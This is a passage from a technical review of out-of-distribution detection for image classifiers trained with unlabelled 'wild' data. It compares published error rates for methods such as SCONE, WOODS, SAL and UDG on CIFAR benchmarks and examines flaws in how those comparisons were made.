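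The same trade-off appears with larger photographs. Bai and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID, added noise to produce the shifted images, and used photographs of plants as outliers, with the same mixing fractions. SCONE's accuracy on noisy images was 65.34 percent, compared with 44.46 percent for WOODS, and its accuracy on clean images was 87.64 percent, compared with 86.49. But its FPR95 was also higher, at 27.13 percent compared with 10.50. They give no OE result for this test.

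### Benchmarks that sort images by class

In SCONE's experiments, the shifted images are altered copies of ID images. An OOD test set can also include ID classes by accident. Many tests treat all of CIFAR-10 as ID and all of TinyImageNet as OOD, although "dog" is a CIFAR-10 class and TinyImageNet includes golden retrievers and Chihuahuas. These tests count rejecting those dogs as correct because the images come from a different dataset.

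In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the CIFAR benchmarks to avoid this. If a whole class matched an ID class, they moved it to the ID side. They then searched the remaining classes for individual images that show an ID class. For CIFAR-10, these two steps moved 1,207 of the 10,000 TinyImageNet test images and 1,305 of the 36,500 Places365 images. SVHN and Textures stayed entirely OOD.

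The change raised the FPR95 of published detectors on TinyImageNet from 0.46 to 55.0 percent for ODIN, from 1.56 to 50.6 percent for an energy detector, and from 0.01 to 68.6 percent for maximum classifier discrepancy.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. The ID test set now has 11,207 images, so a detector with 95 percent recall must accept 10,647 of them. Only 10,000 come from CIFAR-10, so it must accept at least 647 of the 1,207 relabelled images, or 54 percent. If it separates the two collections perfectly but can't tell dogs from anything else within TinyImageNet, it must also accept about 54 percent of the outliers. ODIN and the energy detector accept close to that share.

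Something else seems to have changed as well. ODIN's AUROC fell from 99.8 to 88.8 percent, but given the reported FPR95, relabelling 1,207 images could have lowered it only to about 91 percent. The tests may have used differently prepared copies of TinyImageNet.

### Finding the known classes in the unlabelled data

Yang and colleagues also changed the training task. The labelled set is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the unlabelled set is the TinyImageNet training set, which is mostly outliers but includes some known classes. Their method, *unsupervised dual grouping* (UDG), tries to recover the ID images and use the rest for OE. In each epoch, it

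1. computes the features of all labelled and unlabelled images;
2. divides the images into 1,000 groups with K-means, or 2,000 for CIFAR-100;
3. finds the groups in which more than 80 percent of the images belong to one known class, and gives the unlabelled images in them that class;
4. trains the classifier on the enlarged labelled set and flattens its predictions on the remaining unlabelled images.

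For instance, a group with 42 labelled dogs and 8 unlabelled images is 84 percent dogs, so the 8 images join the dog class. A group with 35 labelled dogs and 15 unlabelled images is only 70 percent dogs, so all 15 are treated as outliers in training. UDG rebuilds the labelled set from the original labels every epoch, so an early mistake can be corrected later. UDG also trains a second output to predict each image's group.

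On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, FPR95 averaged over six outlier sets was 50.53 percent for OE and 36.22 percent for UDG. Most of the reduction came from recovering in-distribution images, which alone lowered the rate to 40.93 percent. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 80.06 percent for OE and 75.45 percent for UDG.

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, CVPR 2023) found that UDG's grouping assigned the correct class to fewer than 1 percent of the unlabelled ID images in each epoch. One reason is that the features of TinyImageNet dogs are further from the CIFAR-10 dog average than those of CIFAR-10 dogs are. The two groups of dogs are more alike in their energies than in their features.

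Lu and colleagues therefore replace K-means with *optimal transport*, a method for finding the most efficient way to distribute material among destinations. Here the images are the material and the groups are the destinations. Each group receives an equal total weight, and each image's weight depends on its energy, so that images with confident predictions tend to gather in the same group while those with uncertain predictions spread over many. As in UDG, when one class dominates a group, the group's unlabelled images are assigned to that class. A further loss trains the network to give two altered versions of the same image similar features.

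The published FPR95 fell to 8.53 percent on CIFAR-10 and 41.05 percent on CIFAR-100, but part of this improvement comes from a new detection score, *T-energy*, which divides the logits by a temperature T before computing the energy, then multiplies the result by T. With a large T, it ranks images almost entirely by their average logit.

In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the methods using the same scores. Their own method, PSA, adds unlabelled images with a very low energy to the ID set, treats those with a high energy as outliers, discards the rest as uncertain, and then retrains the network. The table gives average FPR95.

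| ID dataset | Score | UDG | Optimal transport | PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax | 36.22 | 22.79 | **13.06** |
| CIFAR-10 | T-energy | 21.57 | 8.53 | **7.60** |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum softmax | 75.45 | 76.90 | **60.37** |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 76.27 | 74.16 | **70.69** |
| CIFAR-100 | T-energy | 74.59 | 41.05 | **32.74** |

On CIFAR-100, optimal transport performs much better than UDG only when it uses the T-energy score. Switching from maximum softmax to T-energy lowers its FPR95 by 36 points but raises its AUROC by only half a point, from 81.96 to 82.44 percent. The switch therefore helps mainly near 95 percent recall, and an operator with a different recall target might gain much less.

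PSA's lead on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain. The 22.79 percent for optimal transport comes from a rerun by Peng and colleagues, while Lu and colleagues reported 13.55 percent with the same score, only half a percentage point worse than PSA. The evidence for leaving out uncertain images is better. When PSA did not discard these images, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.06 to 20.49 percent.

### Paying for a few labels

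An operator can ask a person to label some of the wild images instead of guessing which are shifted and which are outliers. Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, use SAL's filter score to choose the images. A person gives each one a known class or marks it as an outlier. The shifted images then join the classifier's training data, and the outliers train a separate detection output.

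The table shows the results on SCONE's CIFAR-10 mixture with Textures as the outliers.

| Labels bought | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SCONE) | 85.56 | 37.15 |
| 100 | 86.62 | 22.16 |
| 500 | 89.96 | 7.50 |
| 1,000 | 90.31 | 4.91 |
| 2,000 | 91.09 | 3.60 |

Even 100 labels help, and most of the improvement comes from the first 500. With 1,000 labels, FPR95 on SVHN is 0.12 percent and accuracy on noisy images is 88.26 percent, compared with 10.86 percent and 84.69 percent for SCONE. The labels improve both figures, whereas SCONE's margin improves one but worsens the other.

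The choice of images to label matters, but less than having labels at all. With 1,000 images chosen at random, FPR95 on Textures was 9.45 percent, far below SCONE's. Choosing images by energy was slightly worse, at 10.89 percent.

With only 100 labels, the choice of which images to label matters more. The 100 highest-scoring images included 43 outliers, 57 noisy images and no clean ID images. Only 6 of the 100 images nearest the filter's usual cut-off were outliers, and labelling these gave an FPR95 of 41.72 percent, although such ambiguous cases might be expected to be the most informative. Labelling clean ID images doesn't provide the examples of outliers that a detector needs.

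The paper also gives a bound on the classifier's error on shifted images, but the version in its main text can't support these results. It includes a term that is at least twice the largest possible loss, so it holds for any classifier. The experiments are better evidence, although their labels come from the datasets, and a real annotator would mislabel some noisy 32-by-32-pixel images.

### Should a detector flag a change of appearance at all?

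Researchers disagree about what the detector should reject. In the SCONE paper, Bai and colleagues say that it should flag only unknown classes, so a noisy image of a dog counts as in-distribution if dogs are a known class. Yang and colleagues describe the general task as rejecting inputs with a change of class, a change of appearance, or both. Their benchmark nevertheless accepts images of dogs from another collection, because they consider the difference in appearance negligible. That argument works for two sets of ordinary photographs, but it leaves open whether to accept a picture badly degraded by noise.

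Rejecting shifted images discards many correct labels. In a stream of 10,000 images, 5,000 of them noisy, SCONE labels about 4,235 of the noisy images correctly when the outliers are house numbers. But accepting the noisy images also means accepting about 765 wrong labels, an error rate of 15 percent compared with about 5 percent on clean images.

Whether to accept the noisy images depends on how bad a wrong label is compared with a human check. At SCONE's error rate, accepting them all is better if a wrong label is less than about 6.5 times as bad as a check. The limit is about 4 times for the network trained only to classify, and about 3.3 times for SCONE on frosted-glass blur. Accepting a blurred picture could therefore be reasonable in a photo album but not in a medical system.

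An operator may also want to know when conditions have changed, such as when a camera lens is dirty, even if most labels are still correct. One score could detect both shifted images and outliers if it ranked clean ID images first, shifted images next and outliers last, with a threshold between adjacent groups. SCONE makes the first threshold harder to place because it brings the energies of noisy images closer to those of clean ones.

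## Do the low error rates survive when test outliers are of a new kind?

The low error rates partly survive on CIFAR-10 and mostly disappear on CIFAR-100. The low averages in the earlier sections, such as 11.53 percent for WOODS and 1.88 percent for SAL on CIFAR-100, come from the seen-outlier setting. In that setting, for example, a detector trained on CIFAR images mixed with images of house numbers only has to reject other images of house numbers.

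Separating CIFAR photographs from house numbers is much easier than recognising anything outside a hundred classes. The network needs only some feature that the house numbers share, and that feature may be useless for detecting cathedrals or woven cloth.

### Random web pictures as the wild outliers

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also ran the harder test. They took the outliers in both the wild data and the validation set from 300K Random Images, then tested on the usual five sources, so neither training nor tuning used the test sources. The table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-100, with π = 0.1 for both WOODS columns. The first and last columns show ID-only methods.

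| Test outliers | Energy score | WOODS, seen outliers | WOODS, new outliers | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.82 | 0.52 | 71.67 | 21.36 |
| LSUN-Resize | 79.47 | 0.38 | 59.27 | 68.18 |
| LSUN-Crop | 35.32 | 0.93 | 15.03 | 15.27 |
| Textures | 79.41 | 17.92 | 61.38 | 40.87 |
| Places365 | 80.56 | 37.90 | 64.19 | 68.37 |
| **Average** | 72.12 | 11.53 | 54.31 | 42.81 |

When the test outliers are of a new kind, the average FPR95 of WOODS rises from 11.53 to 54.31 percent. In a stream of 10,000 inputs with 1,000 outliers, WOODS would miss 543 outliers instead of 115, while still rejecting 450 in-distribution images. The increase is largest for images of house numbers, where the share WOODS misses rises from one in 200 to more than two thirds.

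Training on random web pictures still helped, though. WOODS also scores images by energy, so the first column is a rough baseline for it, and WOODS had a lower false positive rate on every source. Its average was about 18 points below the baseline, compared with 61 points when it had trained on the same kinds of outliers, so roughly 30 percent of the gain carried over to new kinds. This estimate is rough because the network in the first column learned from all 50,000 labelled images instead of 25,000, and WOODS trained for 50 epochs in the new-outlier tests but 100 in the others.

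Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect WOODS to handle new kinds of outliers better than WOODS-alt. Energy already works reasonably well before a network has trained on any outliers, while the separate detection network in WOODS-alt would be no better than guessing without that training. They say some of their experiments supported this, but they give no figures. The table is consistent with it, since LSUN-Crop was by far the easiest source for plain energy and is still the easiest after training. The same concern applies to SAL, whose extra output also starts with no ability to detect outliers.

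### Variety matters as well as novelty

Replacing house numbers with random web pictures makes the test outliers new and also makes the wild outliers much more varied. A further result from Katz-Samuels and colleagues helps separate the effects of these two changes. They held back 1 percent of 300K Random Images, about 3,000 pictures, as test outliers. These pictures come from the same source as the wild outliers, so this is a seen-outlier test.

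WOODS accepts 55.51 percent of these outliers on CIFAR-100, slightly more than its average on the five new sources, even though the wild and test outliers match perfectly. The low headline error rates therefore also depend on each mixture containing a single, fairly narrow kind of outlier.

Some of the accepted pictures may not be real errors. CIFAR comes from the same web collection as 300K Random Images, and CIFAR-100's hundred everyday classes cover a lot of what people photograph, so some pictures may show a known class despite the cleaning. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, but WOODS accepts 19.82 percent of the held-back pictures there, and Du and colleagues report 10.20 percent for SAL. Both rates are still far above the averages for single-source mixtures, 3.77 percent for WOODS and 0.71 percent for SAL.

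### Is wild data still worth having?

ASH, in the last column of the table, removes most of a late layer's activations for each image before computing a score. It uses no wild data, yet Du and colleagues report a false positive rate of 42.81 percent for it on CIFAR-100, 11.5 points lower than the rate for WOODS with new kinds of outliers.

Nearly all of this gap comes from SVHN, the house-number dataset. Without it, the averages are 48.2 percent for ASH and 50.0 percent for WOODS. ASH is also clearly better on Textures, but WOODS is better on LSUN-Resize and Places365. Average AUROC over all five sources is almost the same, at 87.8 percent for ASH and 87.4 percent for WOODS. These results suggest that WOODS has no general advantage over a good ID-only method here, but they don't show that ASH is generally better.

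Even this reading needs some caution, because the two results come from different papers. ASH had the advantage of a network trained on twice as many labelled images. The WOODS figure is an average over five runs, with a standard error of 3.9 points on LSUN-Resize alone, and the ASH figures have no error margins. But both papers report identical results for five older ID-only methods, including energy, so the test conditions are probably similar. Applying ASH to a network trained with WOODS would show whether the wild data adds anything to a strong ID-only score, which the present comparison can't.

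On CIFAR-10, the best ID-only method in Du and colleagues' table is KNN+, which scores an image by its distance from nearby training images in a specially trained feature space. Its average FPR95 is 10.30 percent, only slightly worse than that of WOODS with new outliers.

### WOODS and SAL on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, WOODS keeps about 80 percent of its improvement over the plain energy score when the test outliers are of a new kind, compared with 30 percent on CIFAR-100. Its average FPR95 is 9.64 percent on new kinds of outlier and 3.77 percent on the kind seen in training, while the energy score's is 32.87 percent. With only ten classes, the ID images probably differ more from random web pictures, so the boundary the network learns from those pictures also excludes other kinds of outlier.

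Du and colleagues ran SAL on the same test, again with π = 0.1.

| Test outliers | WOODS, FPR95 | SAL, FPR95 | WOODS, AUROC | SAL, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 5.70 | **4.94** | **98.54** | 97.53 |
| LSUN-Resize | 4.13 | **3.46** | **99.01** | 98.15 |
| LSUN-Crop | **1.31** | 2.73 | **99.66** | 98.23 |
| Textures | 17.92 | **11.60** | 96.43 | **97.21** |
| Places365 | 19.14 | **14.76** | 95.74 | **96.25** |
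| **Average** | 9.64 | **7.50** | **97.88** | 97.47 |

On new kinds of outliers, SAL still has a lower average FPR95 than WOODS, but its advantage is smaller. It accepts about four fifths as many outliers as WOODS, compared with about a fifth as many when the outliers were of a seen kind. SAL's error rate is also ten times as high as it was on seen outliers. Its ID accuracy is lower than that of WOODS, at 93.48 percent compared with 94.74.

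SAL has a worse AUROC than WOODS on three of the five sources, but a better FPR95 on two of those three. The cause may be the ID images among SAL's candidate outliers, which probably harm AUROC more than FPR95. An operator who wants to accept 99 percent of ID images might therefore do better with WOODS, although neither paper reports the error rate at that threshold.

SAL's gains on Textures and Places365 are large enough to take seriously, but its FPR95 advantage on SVHN is smaller than the one-point standard error of the WOODS result.

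### The effect of a purer mixture

The high error rates might be due to ID images in the wild data, since a low mixing fraction makes learning harder. Katz-Samuels and colleagues varied π from 0.05 to 1, always using 300K Random Images as the wild outliers. The table gives the average FPR95 over the five new sources. "Energy training" is the fixed-weight method of Liu and colleagues.

| π | OE, CIFAR-100 | Energy training, CIFAR-100 | WOODS, CIFAR-100 | OE, CIFAR-10 | Energy training, CIFAR-10 | WOODS, CIFAR-10 |
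|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.4 | 64.9 | **59.1** | 21.4 | 17.5 | **12.5** |
| 0.1 | 73.6 | 62.7 | **54.3** | 17.9 | 13.3 | **9.6** |
| 0.2 | 64.7 | 57.5 | **50.8** | 14.5 | 10.6 | **7.9** |
| 0.5 | 53.1 | 51.8 | **47.9** | 9.0 | 7.4 | **6.5** |
| 1.0 | **45.0** | 46.9 | 46.6 | 5.1 | 5.9 | **5.0** |

WOODS has a clear lead when most of the wild data is ID, the situation its constraints are meant for. At π = 0.1 on CIFAR-100, its average is 19 points below OE's. The lead narrows as the share of outliers grows and disappears at π = 1, where the wild data is all outliers, as OE assumes.

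At that point, OE has a much lower FPR95 than WOODS on two CIFAR-100 tests, with 46.45 against 62.13 percent on SVHN and 51.31 against 56.83 percent on Textures. Energy training has a slightly lower error than WOODS on Places365 and on the held-out images from 300K Random Images, but the differences are within the standard errors. WOODS has the lowest error on both LSUN sets. On CIFAR-10, the three methods are about equal on average, though energy training is slightly better than WOODS on Textures and Places365. An operator who already has a clean set of outliers therefore has little reason to choose WOODS for its error rate, although its ID accuracy is slightly higher than the other two methods'.

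Removing every ID image from the wild data lowers WOODS's average error rate on CIFAR-100 by only about 8 points, from 54.3 to 46.6 percent. Testing on seen outliers instead of new ones lowers it by 43 points, even with the ID images still in the wild data. Contamination is therefore a minor part of the problem on CIFAR-100. When the test outliers are new, no method in the table gets below 45 percent on that dataset, even if its training outliers contain no ID images.

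The effect of π also includes the effect of having more outliers to learn from. The program builds each batch of 128 wild images afresh, drawing each image from the outlier set with probability π. If an epoch is one pass through the 25,000 labelled images, the program draws from the outlier set about 125,000 times over 50 epochs at π = 0.1, and 1.25 million times at π = 1. The training part of 300K Random Images has about 208,000 images, so even at π = 0.1 the network can be trained on tens of thousands of different outliers.

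A real wild sample would probably contain fewer distinct outliers than the experiments used. If an operator collected 25,000 ID images from a stream with π = 0.1, the sample would also include about 2,800 outliers, which training would have to reuse. With a wild sample of that size, error rates on new kinds of outliers may therefore be higher than the published ones.

With seen outliers, WOODS is good at every mixing fraction. Du and colleagues' results for it on CIFAR-100 average 9.3 percent at π = 0.05, 8.3 at 0.2 and 3.6 at 0.9. (At π = 0.1, the figures they list under its name are those of WOODS-alt.)

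### Outliers that resemble the ID data

New outliers are not always harder to recognise than familiar ones. Du and colleagues tested familiar outliers that are hard to recognise, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, with π = 0.1. The wild data contained CIFAR-100 training images and the test used CIFAR-100 test images, so the detector had already trained on examples of every outlier class. SAL had an FPR95 of 24.51 percent and an AUROC of 95.55, compared with 38.92 percent and 93.27 for WOODS.

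For a CIFAR-10 classifier, then, outliers that resemble the ID data cause more errors than outliers of a new kind. SAL accepts 24.51 percent of these similar but previously seen outliers, compared with an average of 7.50 percent of the new ones. The gap is wider for WOODS, at 38.92 against 9.64 percent.

A second test divides CIFAR-100, with the first 50 classes as ID and the last 50 as OOD. In the dataset's usual alphabetical order, lions and maple trees are ID, while tigers and oaks are OOD. SAL had an FPR95 of 29.71 percent and WOODS 41.28 percent, and their ID accuracy was almost the same.

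Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because a blurry 32-by-32-pixel tiger can look much like a lion. But LoD made far fewer errors than SAL when Geng and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 by class, so at least part of SAL's error there came from its filter or training.

In all of these tests, the wild data includes the outlier classes that appear later. Outliers that are both close to the known classes and absent from the wild data would presumably be harder still to detect. For example, training a CIFAR-10 classifier with wild data that contained house numbers and textures would do little to help it reject pickup trucks.

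### Cropped and resized pictures

The TinyImageNet comparison of SAL with STEP, TSL and LoD also tests performance on unseen outliers, because the wild data contains either the cropped or the resized version of the pictures and the test uses the other.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Du and colleagues report that SAL has an FPR95 of 43.11 percent on resized pictures and 19.30 percent on crops. Both versions come from the same collection, so the subjects in training and testing are much the same. The novelty is therefore mild, yet both error rates are more than ten times SAL's average of 1.88 percent on the standard sources.

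Resized pictures are probably harder outliers for any detector, because they show a whole object, as most CIFAR images do, while a crop may show only an ear or a patch of grass. The difference between the two directions may therefore have little to do with training. Training and testing SAL on the same version, for each version in turn, would show how much of the error comes from switching versions between training and testing.

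LoD's lower error on the resized pictures shows that its advantage over SAL carries over to at least this small change in the outliers.

### When is the seen-outlier setting realistic?

The defence of the seen-outlier setting is that wild data comes from where the detector will be used. Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue that such data is often "a much better match" for the test-time outliers than an offline collection, and they intend the setting to represent a stream whose outliers remain stable. Geng and colleagues make the same case, as do Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025) in *Medix*, a later version of their median-filter paper.

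The argument is sound for some deployments. If a sorting machine keeps receiving the same few foreign objects, a detector trained on those objects should do well, and it doesn't need to recognise other kinds. An error rate averaged over new sources of outliers would be too pessimistic for that machine. But the results for 300K Random Images show that the outliers also have to be narrow in kind, which is plausible for a sorting machine but much less so for a service that accepts any photograph from the public.

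The experiments take the wild and test outliers from the same dataset, so they don't test the claim that wild data matches deployment. The guarantees for WOODS and SAL likewise apply to outliers from the distribution that supplied the wild data. Stronger evidence would come from training a detector with outliers collected from a real stream during one period and testing it on outliers from the next.

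Even a stable stream can produce new kinds of outlier if many kinds are rare. Suppose half of all outliers belong to a few common kinds, and the other half to 500 rare kinds that each account for one outlier in a thousand. At π = 0.1, a sample of 10,000 wild images contains about 1,000 outliers, and each rare kind has a 37 percent chance of being absent. About 18 percent of future outliers will then be of kinds missing from that sample.

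If the detector accepts 10 percent of outliers of familiar kinds and 55 percent of those of new kinds, its overall FPR is about 18 percent, and more than half of the outliers it misses are of new kinds. A sample ten times as large would contain almost all of the rare kinds, so collecting data for longer can solve this version of the problem, though it can't help with kinds that first appear after the sample was taken.

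An operator can estimate the share of future outliers of new kinds by asking a person to sort a sample of outliers by kind. In a stable stream, the chance that the next outlier is of a new kind is roughly the share of sampled outliers that are the only one of their kind in the sample. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. In the example, about 184 of the 1,000 outliers would be the only one of their kind, which gives the correct answer of 18 percent.

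With seen outliers, Medix leads WOODS by 1.32 points on CIFAR-100. Changing the wild outliers to random web pictures changes the result for WOODS by more than thirty times that amount. A ranking based on seen outliers is therefore weak evidence about which method to use when new kinds of input are expected.

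## How can published results be compared fairly?

Two tables can list the same method, dataset and metric but report results from different experiments. The comparison between SAL and WOODS is worth checking in detail because later papers repeat its figures.

### One comparison, row by row

Du and colleagues compare SAL with different versions of WOODS on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, but label both "WOODS". On CIFAR-100, they report that SAL lowers the average FPR95 from 7.80 percent to 1.88 percent. The 7.80 percent belongs to WOODS-alt, the variant with a separate detection network. Katz-Samuels and colleagues report 11.53 percent for plain WOODS in that setting. On CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues use the figures for plain WOODS, although WOODS-alt did better there too.

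| ID dataset | Row | Places365 | Textures | Average FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WOODS, original paper | 37.90 | 17.92 | 11.53 | 74.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | WOODS-alt, original paper | 29.58 | 9.12 | 7.80 | 75.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | "WOODS", SAL paper | 29.58 | 9.12 | 7.80 | 75.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | WOODS, original paper | 12.49 | 5.95 | 3.77 | 94.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | WOODS-alt, original paper | 11.51 | 2.11 | 2.76 | 94.71 |
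| CIFAR-10 | "WOODS", SAL paper | 12.49 | 5.95 | 3.77 | 94.84 |

SAL has the lowest average error whichever variant of WOODS is included. Its average error is 84 percent lower than that of plain WOODS on CIFAR-100 and 81 percent lower on CIFAR-10. Compared with WOODS-alt, it is 76 percent lower on CIFAR-100 and 74 percent lower on CIFAR-10.

Mixing the variants is more of a problem for anyone who uses the rows for another purpose. The error of each WOODS variant roughly triples between ten classes and a hundred, but a reader relying on the SAL paper alone would conclude that WOODS's error only doubles, from 3.77 to 7.80 percent.

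It is also unclear which variant produced some of the other WOODS figures in the SAL paper. The original WOODS paper has no counterpart to the near-OOD results (38.92 and 41.28 percent) or to the CIFAR-100 results with seen outliers at other mixing fractions. The error should fall as outliers become more common, but the average is 8.3 percent at π = 0.2, higher than the 7.8 percent copied from the original paper at π = 0.1. The new runs may have used different code, data splits or tuning.

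Du and colleagues also compare SAL with ID-only methods. They single out KNN+, which has an average FPR95 of 46.40 percent on CIFAR-100, and report an improvement of 44.52 points. ASH does better than KNN+ in the same table, with an average FPR95 of 42.81 percent and higher AUROC and ID accuracy, and SAL improves on its FPR95 by 40.93 points. KNN+ is a defensible choice as a single baseline for both datasets, because its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is much lower than that of ASH (10.30 against 17.03 percent). Abbas and colleagues also use KNN+ for their headline result, a 40.98-point gain for Medix.

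Headline gains can also shrink when compared with newer baselines. WOODS leads Mahalanobis by 48 percentage points, but it leads ASH, which appeared later, by 31. All these papers write such differences with a percent sign, so a "7.36%" improvement over OE is a difference of 7.36 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 39 percent.

### What else has to match

In the SAL tables, the ID-only methods have twice as many labelled images as the wild-data methods, but only the wild-data methods have examples of the outliers. Training the ID-only methods on the same 25,000 labelled images as the wild-data methods would isolate the value of the wild data.

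Katz-Samuels and colleagues start from a network "pre-trained on the CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100 data", but they don't specify whether it was trained on all 50,000 images or only the labelled half. The accuracies suggest it was all 50,000. On CIFAR-10, WOODS finishes at 94.84 percent, the same as the network trained on all the images. On CIFAR-100, with random web pictures as 5 percent of the wild data, it finishes at 75.92 percent, compared with 75.96 percent for the network trained on all the images. A network that had only ever been trained with half the labels would probably be less accurate.

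If the starting network was trained with all the labels, it had already learned to classify the supposedly unlabelled ID images in the wild data. Networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on, so those images would be easier to tell from outliers than the new ID images that a deployed system receives. Du and colleagues state that their classifier learns from the 25,000 labelled images, but they list the same 75.96 percent accuracy when they test their filter score without the second stage. Retraining the starting network on the labelled half alone could settle the question for both methods.

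Both papers exclude 70 percent of most outlier datasets from testing. Katz-Samuels and colleagues (WOODS) use 30 percent of that part for validation, which leaves 49 percent of the dataset for training, while Du and colleagues (SAL) mention no validation set. For Textures, that would give about 2,760 different training outliers for WOODS and 3,950 for SAL, although a fixed wild sample at π = 0.1 needs only about 2,800.

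The two papers also divide SVHN differently. Du and colleagues use its official training and test sets instead of a 70/30 split, so the SVHN entries for WOODS and SAL come from different test images. This matters little because both error rates are near zero, and the gap between 0.12 and 0.07 percent is only 13 images in a test set of 26,032.

A fair comparison uses the same mixing fraction, π, for both methods. On CIFAR-100, Medix's gain over WOODS is 1.32 points at π = 0.5. Comparing Medix's 5.42 percent at that setting with the better-known WOODS figures for π = 0.1 would inflate the gain to 2.4 points over WOODS-alt or 6.1 over plain WOODS.

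SAL's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 3.5 points higher with ResNet-18 than with ResNet-34. That difference is fourteen times the gap between SAL and LoD on the standard network, so the two methods can't be ranked using results from different networks.

The number of epochs can also be ambiguous. According to the SAL tables, all methods trained for 100 epochs, but SAL trains its classifier for 100 epochs and then fine-tunes for another 100. WOODS also runs for 100 epochs after pre-training. Small details can prevent exact replication too. Katz-Samuels and colleagues report a momentum of 0.09, while Du and colleagues, following the same set-up, use 0.9. The 0.09 is probably a misprint, so it is worth checking the released code before reimplementing WOODS.

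The WOODS figures are averages over five runs, and the SAL figures are averages over ten. The figures for ID-only methods have no margins. Du and colleagues give margins for SAL but don't define them in their table. These could be standard deviations or standard errors, and over ten runs a standard deviation is about three times the standard error.

The standard errors the WOODS paper gives for its averages also look wrong. On CIFAR-100, OE has standard errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the five sources, and the paper gives 0.4 for the average, which is their mean. If the runs on different sources are independent, the standard error of the average is the square root of the summed squares divided by five, or about 0.2. The same correction lowers the standard error for energy training on CIFAR-10 from 3.5 to 1.9 points. For WOODS-alt on CIFAR-100, the printed standard error of 0.5 for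 the average is larger than that for any of the five sources, so it may be a misprint.

**ID accuracy.** An operator wants to know what share of ID images the system both accepts and labels correctly. On CIFAR-100 at 95 percent recall, that share is between 70.22 and 75.22 percent for WOODS-alt and between 68.71 and 73.71 percent for SAL. The ranges overlap because a detector may mostly reject images that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway. Neither paper reports the share, although computing it takes one extra line of code.

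### Choosing settings without labelled outliers

In the seen-outlier experiments, Katz-Samuels and colleagues validated with known outliers from the same source as the test outliers. WOODS, OE and energy training all had this advantage, so the ranking within the paper is reasonably fair, although WOODS had more combinations of settings to choose from. The error rates are harder to defend as forecasts of performance in deployment, because an operator with a labelled sample of the outliers the detector will face could also train on it.

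Later papers haven't resolved the problem. Du and colleagues give fixed values for SAL without explaining how they chose them. Abbas and colleagues tuned Medix for OOD performance. LoD needs no filtering threshold, but Geng and colleagues found that the best ratio of labelled to wild images differs between Places365 and Textures, so choosing the ratio for each source requires labelled outliers.

In an appendix, Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe a procedure that avoids them. It applies the mixture identity to a held-out sample:

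1. Set aside some labelled ID images and some wild images before training.
2. Train one detector for each combination of settings.
3. For each detector, find the threshold that accepts 95 percent of the held-out ID images.
4. Count how many held-out wild images it accepts at that threshold.
5. Keep the detector that accepts the fewest.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues derive a guarantee for this procedure from the theory of Blanchard and colleagues, with the usual factor of 1/π.

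A rough calculation shows when the procedure is likely to work. Suppose there are 7,500 held-out images of each kind, π is 0.1, and the two detectors have error rates of 8 and 13 percent. The better one should accept about 37 fewer of the 750 outliers. Chance differences in which ID images the detectors reject add noise to this count. If the detectors share half of their wrongly rejected ID images, the noise has a standard deviation of about 26 images, and the procedure picks the better detector roughly nine times in ten. At π = 0.01, the expected difference is fewer than four images and the noise is similar, so the procedure does little better than chance.

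The procedure is practical for the mixtures in the published experiments, and researchers have little reason to keep using labelled outliers for those mixtures. When outliers are very rare, an operator needs a much larger held-out sample, or settings chosen in advance on other datasets.

### Flaws in the test outliers

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), who introduced the CSI detector, reported that the widely shared copy of LSUN-Resize contains artificial noise from faulty image processing, and they made a corrected version. A network can learn to recognise such noise without learning anything about scenes.

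The published error rates on CIFAR-100 suggest that this has happened. The next table gives FPR95.

| Method | LSUN-Resize | LSUN-Crop | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (ID-only) | 21.23 | 91.18 | 88.83 |
| CSI (ID-only) | 91.55 | 38.10 | 82.25 |
| WOODS, seen outliers | 0.38 | 0.93 | 37.90 |
| WOODS, new outliers | 59.27 | 15.03 | 64.19 |

LSUN-Resize and Places365 both contain low-resolution pictures of scenes. When WOODS trains on wild outliers from the same source as the test images, it accepts 0.38 percent of LSUN-Resize images and 37.90 percent of Places365 images. When the wild outliers are random web pictures, the two rates are close together. We would expect this pattern if the network learned the noise in LSUN-Resize whenever the wild data contained it. Places365 also covers more kinds of scene, which could account for some of the difference, and only a test on the corrected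 images could separate the two causes. CSI's result shows that the noise doesn't help every detector.

One flawed source can change a ranking. In the WOODS paper, Mahalanobis has the lowest average false positive rate among the ID-only methods, 59.63 percent, compared with 70.26 percent for CSI. Without LSUN-Resize, Mahalanobis averages 69.2 percent and CSI 64.9 percent. The order of SAL, WOODS-alt, WOODS and OE doesn't change.

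A second flaw is that some supposed outliers show ID classes. If a share c of an outlier set does, a detector that rejects every true outlier and accepts 95 percent of the rest, as it does with other ID images, will have a measured FPR95 of 0.95c. Yang and colleagues found CIFAR-10 classes in 1,305 of 36,500 Places365 images, so such a detector would have an FPR95 of 3.4 percent on that set. SAL's published FPR95 on Places365 is 2.57 percent. If Du and colleagues' copy has the same share of CIFAR-10 classes, SAL must be rejecting some of those pictures more often than ordinary ID images. It could do so by learning what Places365 pictures look like in general, which would lower its FPR95 even though the rejected pictures show ID classes.

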